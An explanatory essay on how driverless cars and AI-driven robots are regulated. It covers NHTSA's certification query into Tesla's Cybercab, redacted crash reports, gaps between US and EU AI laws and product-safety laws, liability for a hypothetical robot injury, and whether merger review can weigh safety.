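American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, the maker declares that a vehicle meets them, and the agency investigates if it has doubts. NHTSA explained this process when it opened a query into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi, on September 3, 2026, the day Tesla started commercial rides in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the query involves 1,000 vehicles, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

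Several federal standards are written for cars with a brake pedal and a steering wheel. One requires a foot control for the brakes, as Rivers pointed out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026), and another requires turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. In its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), NHTSA asks how Tesla decided which standards apply, how the Cybercab meets each one, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla did and then removed them, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

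Tesla's best defence is probably that standards written for human drivers, such as those for brake pedals, make no sense in a car without a driver. NHTSA is itself rewriting its rules on pedals, mirrors, wipers and lighting, but the old standards remain in force until it finishes. Amazon's Zoox, whose taxi also lacks a steering wheel, asked NHTSA for permission and got it in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Tesla had a commercial reason not to ask, since a standard exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the agency's query showed that it was "super frustrated" with Tesla, according to Bode (2026), in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*.

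Tesla had to answer under oath by September 30. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Rivers reported that Tesla did answer, but the public file is one sentence declaring its contents confidential. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that Tesla's answers a year earlier, about the original taxi service, also had no public version. NHTSA can read the answers, so secrecy does not prevent enforcement, but independent engineers cannot check Tesla's reasoning.

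The fines are small for a company of Tesla's size. Refusing to answer the agency fully can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. That maximum is less than 0.01% of Tesla's market value, and at the daily rate Tesla would take nearly 14 years to reach it. Lying to the agency can lead to up to 15 years in prison.

An NHTSA query does not stop a release. Tesla still aimed to deliver its first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first build a case that there is a defect or violation. States can act faster. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

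Even a complete victory for Tesla would not be evidence that the Cybercab drives well. The federal standards cover brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection, but none of them tests whether the software detects a cyclist. Ownership makes little difference to this gap, because if Tesla licensed its driving software from an independent lab, it would still certify the whole car, and the agency would still have no test of how the car drives.

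### Crash reports and what redaction hides

NHTSA does not test driving software in advance, so it depends on reports of problems. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report crashes on public roads if the automated driving system or driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed within five days, and many minor crashes once a month.

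A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report from the public: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The agency still sees all three. It tells companies to keep their requests narrow and does not promise to grant them.

Tesla has used these exceptions heavily in its reports on driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculated that Tesla had withheld 99.9% of its written accounts, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert acknowledges that this share is not in itself evidence of danger, because Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do.

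Without these details, outsiders can't do some of the most useful safety research. Suppose crashes doubled in the month after a software update. If the reports identified the software version, a researcher could compare cars that had the update with cars still waiting for it. Without the version, the researcher couldn't tell whether the increase came from the update, bad weather or more driving. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes involving Teslas standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The public can't tell whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars. The Dutch file on Tesla's system is also sealed, so a regulator's approval before sale doesn't guarantee openness.

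Journalists have recovered some of the missing information by comparing the time, place and vehicle in each report with local news. Lambert's team has linked reports to particular deaths this way, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described more matches in November. A match shows that the system was on shortly before the crash, but not that it caused the crash.

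Tesla has been more open about its driverless taxis. In May 2026 it released all 17 crash accounts it had previously withheld. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, though a few were worrying. If so, the withheld evidence mostly favoured Tesla. The release also makes it harder to argue that such accounts must stay secret to protect the business.

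Companies report some crashes to NHTSA late. In its October 2025 *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA told Tesla that many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. A company's duty to report begins only when it learns of a crash. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks afterward, from social media, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports argues in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that a company able to monitor its cars should have to look for crashes.

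Licensing could help here because the lab and the carmaker would keep separate records, whereas an integrated firm would own both sets. NHTSA's crash-reporting order treats driving software as vehicle equipment, so the agency could require reports from a lab that supplied it. Normally only one company has to report each crash, but another must also report if it knows something materially different. A lab whose logs contradicted the carmaker's account would have to file its own report.

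No equivalent system exists for humanoid robots. American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within a day, but they don't have to include the robot's software version or how many hours the robots had run. A company that sells household robots must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Nobody outside the companies could use these reports to calculate injuries per robot-hour.

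### The gap between AI law and product law

Frontier AI laws apply to the lab and mostly cover catastrophes, while product safety rules apply to the machine's maker and mostly cover ordinary injuries. A faulty model update that injures many people one at a time can fall outside both.

Suppose an update makes thousands of robots grip too hard, and they seriously injure 60 people on the same day. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or something like a crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A robot that misjudges its grip has probably done none of these. SB 53 separately requires labs to report a loss of control that injures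 even one person, but it is unclear whether gripping too hard counts as a loss of control. The law also does not give California the power to block a release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California usually allows 15 days. Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will require large labs to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a lab followed its published framework, but if the framework leaves out robots, the audit may leave them out too.

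Congress has not filled the gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals in early December, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. That liability could matter more for robots than anything in the state laws, because a passer-by has no contract with the lab.

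The European Union's rules overlap more. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to a person's health. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can restrict or withdraw a model. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the Act's duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 and to reduce their overlap with the rules on machinery.

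The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more directly relevant to robots. An outside body must assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning. If an ordinary force limiter provides the protection instead, the maker can often do the assessment itself, which gives companies another reason to keep safety functions separate from the model. Someone who changes a robot's hardware or software in a way its maker did not plan, and thereby creates a new hazard, can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. A lab that changes a model on its own servers might take on those duties, although a maker that planned for updates would probably keep them.

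| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties fall on |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The lab |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The lab |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | The lab |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The lab |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Postponed to August 2028 | Usually the maker |
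| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | The maker |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | Revised in 2025, voluntary | The maker and the installer |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must balance | In development | The maker |

The ISO standards are voluntary, but customers and insurers often insist on them, and a court may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, most of which can safely cut power to their motors. A robot that has to balance can fall if it does this, so engineers are writing a separate standard for such robots.

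### One injury under each arrangement

In a hypothetical case, a humanoid robot is restocking shelves in a shop when a new version of its model mistakes a customer's sleeve for a folded towel. The robot grips her arm and breaks her wrist. Its force limiter should have prevented the injury, but the robot's maker had set the limit too high. Her losses come to 200,000 euros or dollars, and a court assigns 70% of the blame to the model and 30% to the limiter.

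If this happens in Europe and the robot reached the market after December 9, 2026, the new EU Product Liability Directive applies. The customer does not have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The court can order the companies to hand over evidence. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect or the cause once she shows that it is likely. The directive counts software as a product, even when it runs on a remote server, and a company remains liable for defects that its updates introduce.

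Under a licence, she can therefore sue the maker for the robot and the lab for its defective component. Each is liable for the full €200,000. If the maker has gone bankrupt, she can collect everything from the lab. If the maker pays, it can try to recover €140,000 from the lab, but their contract may forbid this. A disclaimer like Google's could affect which company pays, but it can't reduce what the customer receives. The lab might avoid liability if it shows that the maker's design, rather than the model, caused the defect.

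Someone injured by an integrated firm's robot can sue a single company, which cannot shift the blame to a separate supplier. But businesses under common ownership may still be separate companies. A parent company is not automatically responsible for its subsidiary's debts, so a group that put its robots into a thinly funded subsidiary could limit how much the injured person recovers. Under the EU's product liability directive, a sister company that supplied the defective AI model would still be liable as the model's manufacturer.

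In the United States, liability depends on the state. Someone injured by a robot would probably claim that it had a defective design or inadequate warnings, or that the companies behind it were negligent. Suppliers of defective components can be liable, but courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to go forward without deciding whether the chatbot was defective.

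Many states also limit each defendant's liability to its share of the blame. In those states, the customer could collect $140,000 from the lab and $60,000 from the maker. If the maker had no money or insurance, she would lose the $60,000. An integrated firm would owe her the full $200,000.

| Arrangement | Under the EU directive | In a US state that divides liability by share |
|---|---|---|
| One company makes the model and the robot | It owes €200,000 | It owes $200,000 |
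| Lab and maker are separate companies with one owner | Each owes up to €200,000; the parent usually owes nothing | Lab owes $140,000, maker $60,000 |
| Independent lab licenses the model | Each owes up to €200,000 | Lab owes $140,000, maker $60,000 |
| Maker adapts a model it downloaded | Maker owes €200,000; the lab also may, if the original was defective | Depends on whether the original or the maker's changes caused the error |

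Courts already divide blame between drivers and carmakers. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had bent down to pick up his phone. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers relied partly on data that their own expert recovered from the car after Tesla said the data could not be found. An injured person without such an expert might have lost, so the EU's rules on evidence could prove as important as its rules on who is liable.

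Integration can leave the firm's own workers worse off. In most American states, an injured employee receives compensation from the employer's insurance without proving fault but can't sue the employer. She can still sue a separate company that made the machine, so a factory worker hurt by an independent maker's humanoid could sue the maker and perhaps the lab. If Optimus hurt a worker in a Tesla factory, the maker would also be her employer, and she could usually get only the insurance. Exceptions vary by state, and Texas lets employers opt out of the system. The first people to work beside an integrated firm's robots are often its own employees, so the firm may face the least legal pressure when its robots are newest.

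### Can merger review consider safety?

An agency that reviews a merger can consider safety only as it bears on competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American law on mergers, forbids deals that may substantially reduce competition. If two robot makers compete to have the fewest accidents, a merger that ended that competition could harm customers just as a price rise would. But an agency could not block a lab from buying a robot maker simply because the combined firm might test its robots less carefully.

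Companies also cannot easily defend an anticompetitive deal on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. That case was about an agreement between competitors, not a merger, but merging firms would face the same difficulty.

If a lab bought a robot maker, the more common concern would be that the lab might stop supplying its models to the maker's rivals, or give them worse versions. An agency could make the lab promise to keep supplying them on fair terms. That would also keep independent testers in the market, although the agency's aim would be to protect competition.

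Some mergers may escape review. American rules exempt many deals between companies that the same person controls, and SpaceX described its purchase of xAI in its filing as a transaction between entities under common control. A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would have been harder to exempt, because Musk has only a minority of Tesla's votes.

EU merger law also focuses on competition, but it lets member states intervene to protect public security and certain other interests. In the United States, a Treasury-led committee can review foreign purchases for national security risks. Neither process is designed to assess whether a household robot might injure someone. A legislature that wanted such a test would have to create one, perhaps by requiring the merged firm to keep a safety team that its chief executive could not overrule.
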